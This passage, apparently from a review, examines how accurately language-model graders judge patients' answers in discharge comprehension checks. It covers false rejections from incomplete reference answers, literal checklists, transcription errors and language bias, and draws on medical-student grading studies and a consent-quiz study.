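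A program cannot reliably detect a missing "not", because patients can say the same thing in many ways ("I'm off ibuprofen", "no more ibuprofen for me"). It may help to have the grader first record the patient's plan as "will take" or "will not take" and then compare it with the instructions, but this is also untested.

The studies above do not show how often current models miss a changed unit or a dropped "not". The closest evidence is from Manoranjan and colleagues, who found that two models from 2026 were much more likely to accept a near miss than an absurd suggestion. A hospital can measure the problem directly by changing one element in each of 100 correct answers and counting how many still pass. Even if none do, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent, so a larger test would be worthwhile for high-risk medicines.

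### Repeating the text without understanding it

A grader that has only the text of patients' answers must give identical answers the same verdict, even if one of the patients has misunderstood the instruction. For example, two patients might both type, "Take one tablet twice a day with food." One knows that this means one tablet at breakfast and one at dinner, while the other has copied the line from the screen and plans to take both tablets at breakfast.

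This is a limit of the question, and a better model can't remove it. It is not strictly a false pass, because a nurse who read the same words would accept them too.

A program can detect copying by comparing the answer with the instructions. If they share a long run of words, the system can ask the patient to explain the instruction as they would to a friend. The match should not lower the verdict, since some patients copy to be exact. The comparison won't catch a patient who changes a few words or asks a relative for the answer.

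Questions that require the patient to use the information are harder to answer by copying. The system could ask, "You have breakfast at eight and dinner at six. When will you take your tablets?" Repeating "twice a day with food" does not answer that, and a patient who plans to take both tablets at breakfast is likely to reveal it. The answer is also easy to grade because it should contain two times. No figure is available for how much misunderstanding such questions uncover, so staff should also use the show-me method when a mistake would be serious.

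## When the grader rejects a right answer

A patient whose instructions say "twice daily" might correctly answer "with breakfast and with dinner", but a grader that checks for the word "twice" may mark the answer "incorrect". PaniniQA made a similar error when it gave only partial credit for a complete answer about blood pressure and breathing. A false rejection can result from an incomplete reference answer, an overly literal reading of a checklist, or a failure to match an everyday word to the medical one. If patients speak their answers, the error can also occur in transcription, before the grader receives any text.

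### Reference answers that leave things out

Graders tend to be too generous when they have no reference answer, but a reference answer may not cover every correct answer a patient could give. Suppose the instructions say to call the clinic about fever, spreading redness or drainage from the wound, and the reference answer mentions only the first two. A patient's answer of "if it starts oozing" is correct but matches nothing in the reference.

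Feng and colleagues measured how often this happens with general knowledge questions, using a public collection of answers labeled by comparing each one with a list of references. Two people looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the references. The researchers estimate that about 30 percent of the answers the collection marks incorrect are factually right, while about 4 percent of those it marks correct are wrong. A mismatch with the references is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong than a match is that it is right.

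These gaps also caused errors when models judged answers using only the references. With the three models that Feng and colleagues tested, right answers lost 16 to 20 percent of full credit on average, and wrong answers received 3 to 7 percent. The researchers' own grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise compares it with a short note of facts. A model writes the note from Wikipedia pages after seeing the question but not the answer, so the answer cannot influence it. With FactForm, right answers lost only 8 percent of full credit. The simplest judge was still more accurate on answers that matched the references, so the note is worth using only when an answer doesn't match.

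A hospital could do the same by having the grader check the full discharge instructions before it rejects an answer. In the wound example, the grader would find "drainage" there. How much this would help is hard to predict, because Feng and colleagues used short English questions about well-known facts, and a discharge note contains much less information than Wikipedia.

They also found that when earlier versions of their grader returned "cannot judge" for an answer, the answer was right 79 to 89 percent of the time. There were only 9 to 28 such cases per version, but they suggest that a system should not count "cannot judge" as "incorrect".

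A legal study found the same imbalance. In *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered questions about South Korean fire-safety rules and then judged its own answers against the fire agency's official replies. Two of the researchers also rated the answers, with access to the official replies and the relevant laws. The table gives shares of all answers.

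| | Researchers: correct | Researchers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10.8 percent of all answers, or 15 percent of the right ones. It wrongly accepted 0.9 percent of all answers, or 3 percent of the wrong ones. More than a quarter of the answers it marked "incorrect" were right, even though it was judging its own work.

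According to Chae and colleagues, most of these errors occurred when the official reply was short and the answer gave more specific detail. They also mention right answers that GPT-4o rejected for being too general. They asked the model whether each answer was both factually correct and comprehensive enough, and allowed only a 1 or a 0, so the verdict doesn't show which test an answer failed.

Patients often add detail as well. Someone might write, "One at eight and one at eight, I've set an alarm on my phone," when the reference says "twice a day". Under the three-label rule given earlier, an added claim counts against the patient only if the source document contradicts it, so the alarm doesn't count against this patient.

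### Reading a checklist too literally

A list of required elements avoids some of these problems, but a grader can apply it too literally. *Application of Artificial Intelligence as an Aid for the Correction* (Luordo, Torres Arrese and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with human graders on a cardiology station in a practical exam. In the study, 96 medical students in Madrid each wrote a report on a simulated patient with chest pain, and the graders marked it against a checklist worth 19 points.

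The two experts gave an average of 12.39 points and GPT-4 gave 8.88, a difference of 3.51. A person without medical training came closer to the experts, giving 11.05.

One checklist item was "coronary syndrome/costochondritis" (costochondritis is inflammation where the ribs meet the breastbone). The human graders accepted either diagnosis, but GPT-4 required both, so it clearly rejected a right answer. The item was worth only half a point, so this error explains at most a seventh of the gap.

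The instructions probably explain more, since the prompt required strict grading with no additional assumptions. GPT-4 also received only one section of the report at a time, so a student who recorded a fact under the wrong heading got no credit for it. The experts may also have been generous. Luordo and colleagues point out that tired graders become more lenient and that many examiners favour the student when in doubt.

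GPT-4's scores correlated fairly well with the experts' (0.74), so it ranked the students in a broadly similar order. An exam board could correct a uniformly harsh grader by lowering the pass mark, but that doesn't help in a comprehension check, because each patient sees the verdict on each answer.

Other studies of students' work show that models are not always this strict. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, ChatGPT-4 gave higher scores than physicians in four of six areas, perhaps because it read only transcripts and notes while the physicians also watched videos.

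Nogales, Denizon and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits of Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Clinical Record Rubric Evaluation*, used a more flexible prompt to ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to look for synonyms, colloquial terms and abbreviations before deciding whether a student's record mentioned an item. Claude rejected 148 of the items that professors had credited, or about 6 percent. When professors reviewed these disagreements, they agreed with Claude on 96, which left a false rejection rate of about 2 percent.

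Roughly two-thirds of the apparent false rejections were human grading errors. The real proportion may be lower, because the reviewers could read Claude's reasoning before making a final decision, and it may have swayed them. The two studies used different models and checklists, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the prompt. Still, the result suggests that a model will apply a checklist flexibly if prompted to.

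For a comprehension check, the hospital should write "either of these" where either answer is enough, and split an element such as "amount and frequency" in two. The grader should also give credit for a fact wherever the patient mentions it. For example, if a patient explains when to take a tablet while answering a question about its purpose, the grader should count that as an answer to the next question, about timing.

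### Everyday words, misspellings and mealtimes

Patients rarely use the wording of discharge instructions. They may call furosemide "my water pill", spell it "furosimide" and say they take it "when I get up". A chat-tuned model can usually interpret all three, but whether each is correct depends on the patient's other medicines and habits.

"Water pill" identifies the medicine if the patient takes only one diuretic. If the patient takes both furosemide and HCTZ, the answer could mean either, so the system should ask which one before marking it correct or incorrect.

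Misspellings need similar care because some medicines have names that look alike. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, while hydroxyzine treats itching and anxiety. A program can compare the patient's spelling with the names on their medication list and accept it if only one name is close. If two are close, the program can ask what the medicine is for.

Mealtimes are often the most natural way to describe a schedule. "With every meal" means three times a day for someone who eats three meals, but not for someone who skips breakfast. It also doesn't fit an antibiotic that the patient must take every eight hours, because most people eat all their meals within about twelve hours. The system can ask when the patient eats before grading the answer.

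FactForm's prompt is a useful model for wording such rules. It counts abbreviations, spelling variants and the same quantity in different units as matches, so "half a gram" would match "500 mg". To test its own grader, a hospital can ask staff to write ten right answers to each question in the words their patients use, then count how many the grader rejects. When staff later overturn a rejection, they can add the patient's wording to the reference answer.

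### How a misheard word becomes a wrong verdict

Some systems let patients speak their answers. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and the grader receives only the transcript. If a patient correctly says "fifteen milligrams" and the software writes "fifty", the grader will reject a right answer because the transcript does contradict the instructions.

Medicine names, numbers and short common words are frequent sources of error in speech recognition. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review, reports that commercial systems almost never correctly transcribed "metoprolol succinate", the generic name of Toprol XL, the medicine in the earlier example. Systems from Google and Amazon got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90 percent of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them. If a patient answers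 "uh-uh" when asked whether they may take ibuprofen, the transcript could therefore show no answer.

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It treats a missing "um" the same as a missing "not". In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to compare automatic transcripts of medical conversations with what people had said and rate the clinical impact of each discrepancy. The word error rate corresponded poorly to their ratings. A hospital should therefore count errors in doses, medicine names and negations separately.

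A better grader can't recover a word that is missing from the transcript. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that transcription errors reduced accuracy by similar amounts across language models, and that a single wrong character could change the meaning of a question. Warning the models about possible errors changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for two models and lowered it by about three and a half points for the third. Models that processed the audio directly avoided some of the loss. The speech was synthetic and in Korean, so the size of these effects may differ for real patients.

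The simplest safeguard is to read the transcript back to the patient ("I heard fifty milligrams. Is that what you said?") and grade the answer only after the patient confirms it. Giving the software the patient's medication list may also help, but the software could then transcribe a different medicine as "metoprolol" because metoprolol is on the list, and the wrong answer would pass.

### Accents and speech disorders

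Transcription errors are more common for some groups of patients. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a 2026 review, cites a home healthcare study by Zolnoori and colleagues in which one Amazon service had a median word error rate of 50 percent for Black patients and 33 percent for white patients. *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns*, a 2025 review, cites higher error rates for Scottish speakers than for Americans. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) found that, in a test of Asian learners' spoken English, recognition was worse for the least proficient speakers with the strongest accents.

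Illness can have the same effect. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation* reports that Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, is less accurate on the slurred speech that a stroke can cause. Its accuracy varied a lot between patients. It recognized one patient's speech better than most untrained listeners did, but did worse than all of them on another patient's sentences.

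None of these findings shows how often a transcription error makes a grader reject a right answer. We can still infer fairly safely that extra transcription errors cause more false rejections than false passes, because there are many ways to garble "fifty milligrams" into something wrong and few ways to garble a wrong answer into exactly the right one. Newer software may make fewer errors than the Amazon service did.

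### Second-language writing and literacy

Other researchers have tested grading by changing an answer's wording while keeping its content the same. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a comprehension check. They wrote 40 correct answers to basic science questions in standard American English, then rewrote each with features of second-language English, such as missing articles and unusual word order. Three small open-weight models, instructed to ignore grammar, judged both versions.

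One model, Qwen2.5-7B, rejected two of the 40 answers only in their second-language form. The other two models rejected none. Two rejections could easily be chance, but Qwen was also less confident about the second-language version of 95 percent of the answers. Its average confidence that an answer was right fell from 99 to 94 percent. A drop of this size rarely changes the verdict on a clear answer but might change it on a borderline one.

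The type of question seems to matter. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, found that non-native phrasing lowered essay scores by 0.90 to 1.35 points even when the prompt told the models to disregard style, but had little effect in maths and programming. A question about a dose is more like the maths tasks because it has a definite answer. Asking patients to explain the whole plan in their own words may be more like setting an essay, which is another reason to grade the explanation element by element.

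*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) also found that a model gave lower scores to writers whose first language was Japanese, Korean or Chinese than to speakers of four European languages when human raters had placed their essays in the same band. This is weaker evidence about comprehension checks because the essays came from an English test, where the model was judging partly the quality of the language, and because essays within one band can still differ in quality.

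The bias can also favour patients who don't write in English. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), models' scores for identical content differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the language. Content in languages with less training text often scored higher. For patients who answer in one of these languages, a wrong answer that passes may be a greater danger than a right answer that fails.

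Low literacy is harder to study this way. Jadhav's test included grammar errors and informal language, but people who struggle to read may also give very short answers or misread the question, and editing a fluent answer doesn't reproduce those problems. A hospital would need answers from its own patients. Staff could label them and compare how often the grader rejects right answers from each group. For spoken answers, they could run the grader on both the automatic transcript and one typed by a person. If the grader rejects only the automatic transcript, the transcription caused the rejection.

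### What a false rejection does to patients

The feedback can make a false rejection more confusing. If a patient says "with breakfast and with dinner" and reads "Not quite. Take one tablet twice a day," the correction describes what they already planned to do. A patient who trusts the system will look for a difference between the two answers, and might decide that the correction means two tablets at each meal.

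Other patients may lose confidence in themselves or stop answering. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the studies below measured what patients did after a false rejection. The 2025 review of voice assistants says that people may change their accents to be understood, and advises speech therapists to check whether the technology is causing frustration or psychological harm. Thakkar and colleagues cite research that links low oral health literacy to dental anxiety and to avoiding the dentist. Such patients may quickly give up on a system that keeps marking their answers wrong.

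Repeated errors can also change what a system teaches. Kamalov and colleagues simulated a tutor that chose easier material when a student seemed to be struggling. Two groups had the same ability and starting point, but the tutor wrongly rejected 5 percent of one group's right answers. After 100 steps, that group had learned about 9 percent less. The figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, but a patient-education system that simplifies its explanations after each answer marked incorrect could also withhold details that a capable patient needs.

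### Whether strictness is the safer error

There is a good argument for preferring a strict grader. A false pass usually ends the check and can send a patient home with the wrong dose, while a false rejection wastes a minute of their time on another explanation or a conversation with a nurse.

How strict the grader should be depends on how many false rejections it adds for each false pass it prevents. We can estimate this roughly from Feng and colleagues' results if we treat their average scores as shares of answers. The table compares their strictest model judge with FactForm on 1,000 answers.

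| Wrong answers among the 1,000 | Strict judge: false passes | Strict judge: false rejections | FactForm: false passes | FactForm: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 158 | 15 | 66 |
| 500 | 14 | 99 | 37 | 41 |

When 200 answers are wrong, the strict judge prevents about 9 false passes but causes about 93 more false rejections. It is better only if a false pass does at least ten times as much harm as a false rejection. That seems plausible for a question about the dose of a blood thinner, but not for one about the date of a routine appointment. When half the answers are wrong, a false pass needs to be only two and a half times as harmful, so strictness makes more sense for questions that patients often get wrong.

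The argument also depends on someone reviewing the rejected answers and finding the grader's mistakes. With 200 wrong answers, about 45 percent of the strict judge's rejections would be right answers. A nurse who keeps finding nothing wrong may start to dismiss the alerts, including the real ones. Asking the patient to try again doesn't always help either. If the reference answer omits "drainage", the grader may reject "oozing", "leaking" and "pus" in turn.

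Requiring exact wording doesn't necessarily make patients safer, because a patient can pass by copying the phrase from the screen without understanding it. It also leads the grader to reject more correct answers, mostly from patients who use everyday words or write in a second language. A grader should require the correct dose and timing but accept any wording that expresses them.

When the grader is unsure, a neutral question is often better than a verdict. The system could reply, "You said breakfast and dinner. How many tablets will you take in a whole day?" A patient who was right loses a few seconds, and one who planned to take two tablets at each meal will probably say "four".

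## What tests on medical students' answers show

The closest large body of evidence on these graders comes from medical students' exams, where researchers compare a model's marks on short answers with teachers' marks. The task resembles a comprehension check because the grader has a question and an expected answer, and can give partial credit. However, the students have studied the subject and are not ill.

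### The Sorbonne study

In *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 902 answers from students at Sorbonne University in Paris to 12 exam questions about the liver and digestive system. Two specialists and a radiologist marked each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, roughly meaning incorrect, partially correct or correct. The majority mark became the standard. They marked all the answers again at least three months later to show how consistent a human grader is.

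Each model received the question, one to ten examples of correct answers, any guidelines from the teacher, and a list of students' answers to mark together. Agreement in the table is quadratic weighted kappa. Where a model marked the answers twice, the table gives both results as a range.

| Grader | Agreement with the human standard | Average error in marks | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
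| Humans, compared with each other | 0.90–0.92 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.93 |
| "GPT-4o3" (presumably OpenAI's o3) | 0.82–0.89 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.85 |
| Mistral Pro | 0.56–0.63 | 0.22–0.25 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.54 | 0.26 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 0.29–0.31 | 0.37–0.39 | Not reported |

The average errors give a better idea of how often each model marked an answer wrongly. Every error was either half a mark or a full mark, so Claude must have given the wrong mark to between 6 and 14 percent of answers, GPT-5 to between 12 and 26 percent, and GPT-4o to at least 37 percent.

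Claude came close to the human markers, but the comparison slightly favors Claude. The human figure comes from comparing individual markers with each other, while Claude was compared with their majority vote, which removes some individual mistakes. A model exactly as good as one of these markers would probably have scored a little above 0.92. The markers themselves scored 0.95 to 0.97 against the majority, but that is too high a target because each of them cast one of the three votes.

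Four of the five questions on which the human markers agreed least were also among the worst for both Claude and o3. These were not the questions with the longest or most varied answers. Sidali and colleagues suspect that the questions were imprecise or the guidelines incomplete. Twelve questions are too few to be sure, but a hospital could easily check for the same problem by having two nurses grade a trial set of patients' answers to each question. If the nurses disagree, the question probably needs rewriting before any model grades it.

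### An earlier test in three languages

The Sorbonne agreement figures do not show how many wrong answers received full marks. An older study comes closer to showing this. In *LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education*, Grévisse (2024) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro mark 2,288 answers to 82 questions at the University of Luxembourg. Students wrote 62 percent of the answers in French, 37 percent in English and the rest in German. A single teacher, usually the one who wrote the question, had marked each answer.

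The teacher considered 9 percent of the answers that got full marks from GPT-4 incomplete or wrong, compared with 28 percent of those that got full marks from Gemini. Yet Gemini's average mark was the same as the teachers' (0.68 out of 1), while GPT-4's was slightly lower (0.65). Comparing only the averages would therefore favor Gemini, even though a larger share of its full marks were wrong.

Both models also withheld full marks from many answers that the teachers thought fully correct. GPT-4 was strict in the Madrid cardiology exam too, but OpenAI's models were generous in the optometry study. Whether the models mark too strictly or too generously therefore depends on the test. The language of the answer had little effect on the marks.

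Grévisse also tried telling GPT-4 the teacher's mark in advance. Its full marks then matched the teacher's 98 percent of the time. A hospital that uses a model to double-check a nurse's verdict would not get an independent check if the model saw that verdict first.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are a weak guide to those of current models. Because only one teacher graded each answer, some of the models' apparent errors may have been the teacher's.

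### Differences between models and versions

In the Sorbonne study, GPT-5 agreed with the human graders less than o3 did, although GPT-5 is newer and ran in its advanced reasoning mode. Sidali and colleagues do not explain why.

Rankings also change from one test to another. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, a 2026 study at the Charité hospital in Berlin, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues had four models score 122 case summaries that medical students had written in English or German. With the best prompt, Mistral Large gave exactly the experts' score 77 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 71 percent and GPT-4o 67 percent. In the Paris study, a Mistral model had been far behind Claude. The two studies used different Mistral models and different tasks, so both rankings may be right.

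Two models can differ widely in how closely they agree with experts, even when they use the same marking guide. *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts*, a 2026 study, covers 2,358 answers from dental students, marked with a 12-point guide. DeepSeek-3's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.87 with the experts' scores (1 is perfect agreement), and ChatGPT-4's had 0.64. Even DeepSeek-3 gave exactly the experts' score only 43 percent of the time. Small differences matter less on a 12-point scale than on a three-label one, but readers could wrongly infer from the high correlation that the model usually gave the same score as the experts.

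Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found the same instability outside medicine. No model or prompt was best at every institution, and they conclude that testing a grader in a single setting makes it look more ready for use than it is.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, with ten physicians. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' consensus. The figure for physicians was 0.709. Each physician was compared with a consensus that excluded their own ratings, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in Paris.

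However, the physicians in the German test agreed with each other less than the Sorbonne markers did, so matching a physician was a lower standard. Pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.612, compared with unweighted kappas of 0.81 to 0.87 between the Sorbonne markers. The German test also had no label for partly correct answers, and language models wrote all the answers. It shows that a fast 2026-era grader can judge medical statements about as well as one physician, but not how well it grades answers written by people.

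Developers have since released stronger models, which may well do better. Because the results vary so much, a hospital should test the exact version it plans to use, with its own questions, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model.

### Rewriting the marking guide

The wording of the marking guide can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliably Score Open-Ended Question Assessments*, Olvet, Kruidering and colleagues (2026) had a 2024 version of GPT-4o mark roughly 100 to 160 answers to each of four exam questions from two US medical schools. After each round, teachers reviewed the answers where their marks differed from the model's, decided which mark was right and rewrote the guide. The table gives the agreement between the teachers and the model, measured by weighted kappa.

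| Question | Type of guide | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited tumour syndrome | Points for listed facts | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| How two bacteria survive in cells | Points for listed facts | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Calculating and adjusting a dose | Overall judgement | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Explaining a drug poisoning | Overall judgement | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

Some of the changes were simple. The first question asked for the probability that the patient's sister and her son had the syndrome, and GPT-4o often missed wrong probabilities. The teachers added the phrases "Stephen's sister" and "Alex, the son of the sister" to the guide, and by the third round the model no longer made this error. The required elements of a patient's answer should be just as explicit, for example "the evening dose of insulin" instead of "the dose".

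GPT-4o also marked students down for accurate terms that the guide did not include. Adding alternative phrases to the guide for the bacteria question reduced these errors, but the errors returned when the teachers cut the phrases back.

Adding a model answer was riskier. On the bacteria question, GPT-4o deducted a point from students who left out a detail that was in the model answer but carried no marks. On the poisoning question, agreement fell after the teachers added a model answer. Agreement was high on the dose question even with a model answer, so the problem may be that the grader fails to separate the essential parts of a model answer from the rest.

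The final figure of 0.94 is probably too high, because the teachers rewrote the guide to suit a set of answers and then measured agreement on the same answers. They also corrected their own marks between rounds, sometimes to the mark that GPT-4o had given. Many of these corrections were justified, since the teachers had been too generous with statements that were true but did not answer the question. Still, measuring how much the guide itself had improved would require a new set of answers.

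Even with the improved guide, GPT-4o missed some miscalculations on the dose question and some failures to work out the dose for every six hours. A medication check has to catch these mistakes, but a model can miss them and still have an overall kappa of 0.89.

Marked examples can help too. In the Charité study, adding three scored summaries with the reasons for their scores, plus an instruction to reason step by step, raised Claude's exact agreement from 59 to 71 percent and GPT-4o's from 58 to 67 percent. Mistral Large gained only one percentage point. Sidali and colleagues found no clear link between the number of examples and agreement, but they used only 12 questions and included at least one example in every prompt. The first few examples may provide most of the benefit.

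The number of answers in each prompt may also affect how well a model grades. GPT-4o reached a kappa of only about 0.3 in Paris, but on three of the four US questions it started at 0.65 or higher, before anyone had rewritten the guide. The model versions and questions differed, but the Paris prompts also contained many students' answers at once, and a weaker model may have mixed them up. A hospital can avoid that risk by grading each answer in a separate request.

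### Consistency from one run to the next

Two patients who type the same answer should get the same verdict, but Mistral Pro's marking was too inconsistent to ensure this. Its two sets of marks in the Sorbonne study had a kappa of 0.36, and they agreed less with each other than with the human markers' marks.

If a grader's errors in two runs are unrelated, its agreement with itself should be roughly the product of its agreement with the standard in each run. This rule holds for correlations and is only approximate for weighted kappa. For Mistral Pro, 0.63 × 0.56 is about 0.35, almost exactly the self-agreement Sidali and colleagues measured, so its errors were apparently close to random.

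For Claude, the same calculation gives 0.88 × 0.90, or about 0.79, but its actual agreement with itself was 0.93, so it must have repeated many of its errors. Grading every answer twice would expose many of Mistral Pro's mistakes, because the verdicts would differ, but far fewer of Claude's.

In the Charité study, Stadler and colleagues ran each model five times with the temperature set to zero. With the best prompt, Claude's five runs were almost identical (a kappa of at least 0.99), but 29 percent of its scores differed from the experts'. Mistral Large was less repeatable, with a kappa of 0.80, but matched the experts' scores more often.

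How repeatable a grader seems also depends on the measure. Zhao and Li had GPT score 996 answers from SciEntsBank, a collection of school science answers, three times each. They reported a reliability of 0.977 for the average of the three runs, but two runs gave exactly the same score only 36.1 percent of the time.

Both figures are correct. The first mainly shows that good answers kept scoring higher than bad ones. The second is low partly because each score was the average of five ratings from 0 to 4, so a one-point change in a single rating was enough to prevent an exact match. The average difference between runs was only 0.24 points.

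A small difference in score can still change a verdict. Zhao and Li counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 3, and GPT's average score for answers that really were correct was 3.18. Many correct answers must therefore have scored close to 3, where a slightly lower score in the next run would turn a pass into a rejection. Grading with three labels would probably give much higher exact agreement than 36 percent, but hospitals should measure how often the verdict changes.

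With this pass mark, GPT wrongly passed 77 answers and wrongly rejected 77. These were 10 percent of the wrong answers and 31 percent of the right ones, counting incomplete answers as wrong. Alibaba's Qianwen was stricter, with 44 false passes and 125 false rejections, while DeepSeek had 86 false passes and 73 false rejections. All three models were wrong about the same 89 answers, more than half of GPT's 154 errors, so checking GPT's grades against the other two models' would not have flagged those.

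Marks can vary much more when an answer is unusual. Grévisse had the models mark 373 disputed answers ten times. One question asked for three causes of an inflammation around the heart, and a student had typed only "1. ... 2. ... 3. ...". Gemini's marks for this empty list ranged from zero to full, while GPT-4's matched the teacher's. Gemini also marked inconsistently when the marking guide was short, or when a question asked for three items and the guide listed more, because it sometimes required all of them. Patients get similar questions, such as "Name two reasons to call us".

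### Half-right answers

A model can have high overall accuracy and still grade partly correct answers poorly. Schiött, Ivegren and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs to Grade Clinical Reasoning for Medical Students*, tested seven models as graders on 30 conversations in which students questioned a robot that played a patient. The models labelled whether each student had asked about particular points, such as morning stiffness, using "yes", "no", "partially" or "not applicable".

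The best model, o3-mini, was right 81.8 percent of the time, almost the same as the physicians' 82.5 percent. But when the right answer was "partially", the seven models chose it only 12 to 32 percent of the time (20 percent for o3-mini), compared with 61 percent for the physicians. The physicians' 61 percent is somewhat inflated because their own votes helped decide the right answer, but the gap is large. The models' errors on these items barely affected their overall accuracy because "partially" was the right answer for only 53 of 701 items.

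Other studies found the opposite tendency, with marks too close to the middle of the scale. The models that Corsi and colleagues tested gave the weakest assignments too many marks and the strongest too few. In the Luxembourg study, both models gave a median of a third of the marks to answers that the teacher had marked as completely wrong.

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 17 small open-weight models that graded SciEntsBank answers with the five labels. On the hardest fifth of the answers, even Gemma-3-12B, one of the most robust models, was right only 16.6 percent of the time. Low accuracy on this group was inevitable because difficulty was estimated from the models' own mistakes, so the labels they chose are more informative. As answers got harder, the models increasingly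 labelled correct, contradictory and irrelevant ones "partially correct but incomplete", while they often labelled incomplete answers "correct".

These findings are compatible, because a grader can use the middle label too often and still miss the answers that deserve it. In a comprehension check, such a grader could give "partially correct" both to a patient with a dangerous misunderstanding and to one who forgot a detail. It could also pass a patient who left out how often to take a medicine.

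Asking the grader simpler questions may help. In the Charité study, models generally agreed with the experts more on items with two possible scores than on items with three. However, the two-score items, such as whether the summary identified the patient, were also easier, and most summaries were factually accurate. A grader that checks for each required element still has to make some difficult judgements, but it never has to decide whether the whole answer is "partially correct".

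### From students to patients

Medical students, unlike most patients, have learned the vocabulary of the marking guide. Cong and colleagues found that answers were harder to grade when their meaning or wording was further from the reference answer, though the correlations were modest, mostly between 0.15 and 0.30, and the models were small. Still, GPT-4o rejected some of medical students' accurate terms because they weren't in the guide, so patients' everyday words would probably cause some extra false rejections.

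Patients, however, get easier questions. GPT-4o graded worst when students had to explain how a drug's effects on nerve receptors caused a patient's symptoms. A patient only has to say how many tablets to take and when. A grader might do better on patients' doses than on students' explanations, but worse when patients describe a warning sign in their own words. A hospital could measure the effect of vocabulary by asking staff and patients the same questions and comparing the grader's error rates on their answers.

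The marking guides differ as well. An exam question has one guide for a hundred or more students, so revising it is worth a teacher's time. Discharge instructions vary from patient to patient. A hospital can refine its guides for common instructions, such as how to care for a wound, but if a patient has an unusual schedule for reducing a steroid dose, their answers may be graded with a guide that nobody has tested. For that patient, the first-round results in the US study are a better comparison than the third-round results.

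Students also have a reason to write as much as they can, because they want marks. The Luxembourg answers had a median length of 190 characters. Patients waiting to go home may type only "same as before" or "yes", and exams provide little evidence about how models grade such short replies. Students may also list several possibilities in the hope that one earns a mark, and GPT-4o initially had difficulty scoring these answers. A patient who writes "one or two tablets" may be really unsure how many to take, and the nurse should hear about it.

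Illness could affect the answers in other ways. A patient who is in pain, drowsy from medication or frightened by a new diagnosis may leave a sentence unfinished or answer the previous question. The student studies above do not test for these effects, and they cannot show whether a patient who answers well at noon will still remember the plan that evening.

The biggest difference between grading students and grading patients is the consequence of an error. In an exam, an extra mark on one question can offset a missing mark on another, and students can appeal. Olvet and colleagues point out that exact agreement may be unnecessary when students only pass or fail. Patients act on individual answers, so correctly grading an answer about an appointment date does not make up for passing a wrong answer about an insulin dose. An examiner may reasonably choose the model with the highest kappa, but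 a hospital should first check how many wrong answers about high-risk medicines each model passes.

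## What studies with patients and simulated patients show

A study of an automated comprehension check can test whether the system grades answers correctly, whether the conversation is good, or whether patients know more afterwards. Most health studies test the conversation or what patients know afterwards. Good results on either are weak evidence that the grading is accurate, because a system can explain a discharge plan well and still mark a wrong answer "correct".

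### A consent quiz with a fixed answer key

*Using a chat-based informed consent tool in large-scale genomic research* (Savage, LoTempio and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that real participants used and that involved no language model. Families considering a study of rare genetic diseases could choose between a conversation with staff and a scripted chat. The chat ended with ten multiple-choice questions, which replaced a staff member's judgement of whether the person had understood. Users had to get every question right. After a wrong answer, the chat explained the right one and asked the question again at the end. After a second wrong answer, it emailed the study team.

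Of the 59 people who took the quiz, 76 percent passed on the first attempt and 20 percent on the second. Two people failed twice, and a staff member followed up in both cases.

The program compared each choice with a fixed key, so it could not misjudge an answer the way a language model can. However, a pass did not necessarily show understanding. About 12 people passed on the second attempt, just after the chat had explained the right answers, and some of them may only have remembered which option to pick.

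Of the 19 first-attempt errors, seven were about whether the user would benefit from taking part (the right answer was "Maybe, but not necessarily") and four were about whether there were any risks. Nobody was wrong about payment or giving samples. The errors are more informative than the pass rate because they show a misunderstanding that matters for consent, which the researchers could use to improve the script.

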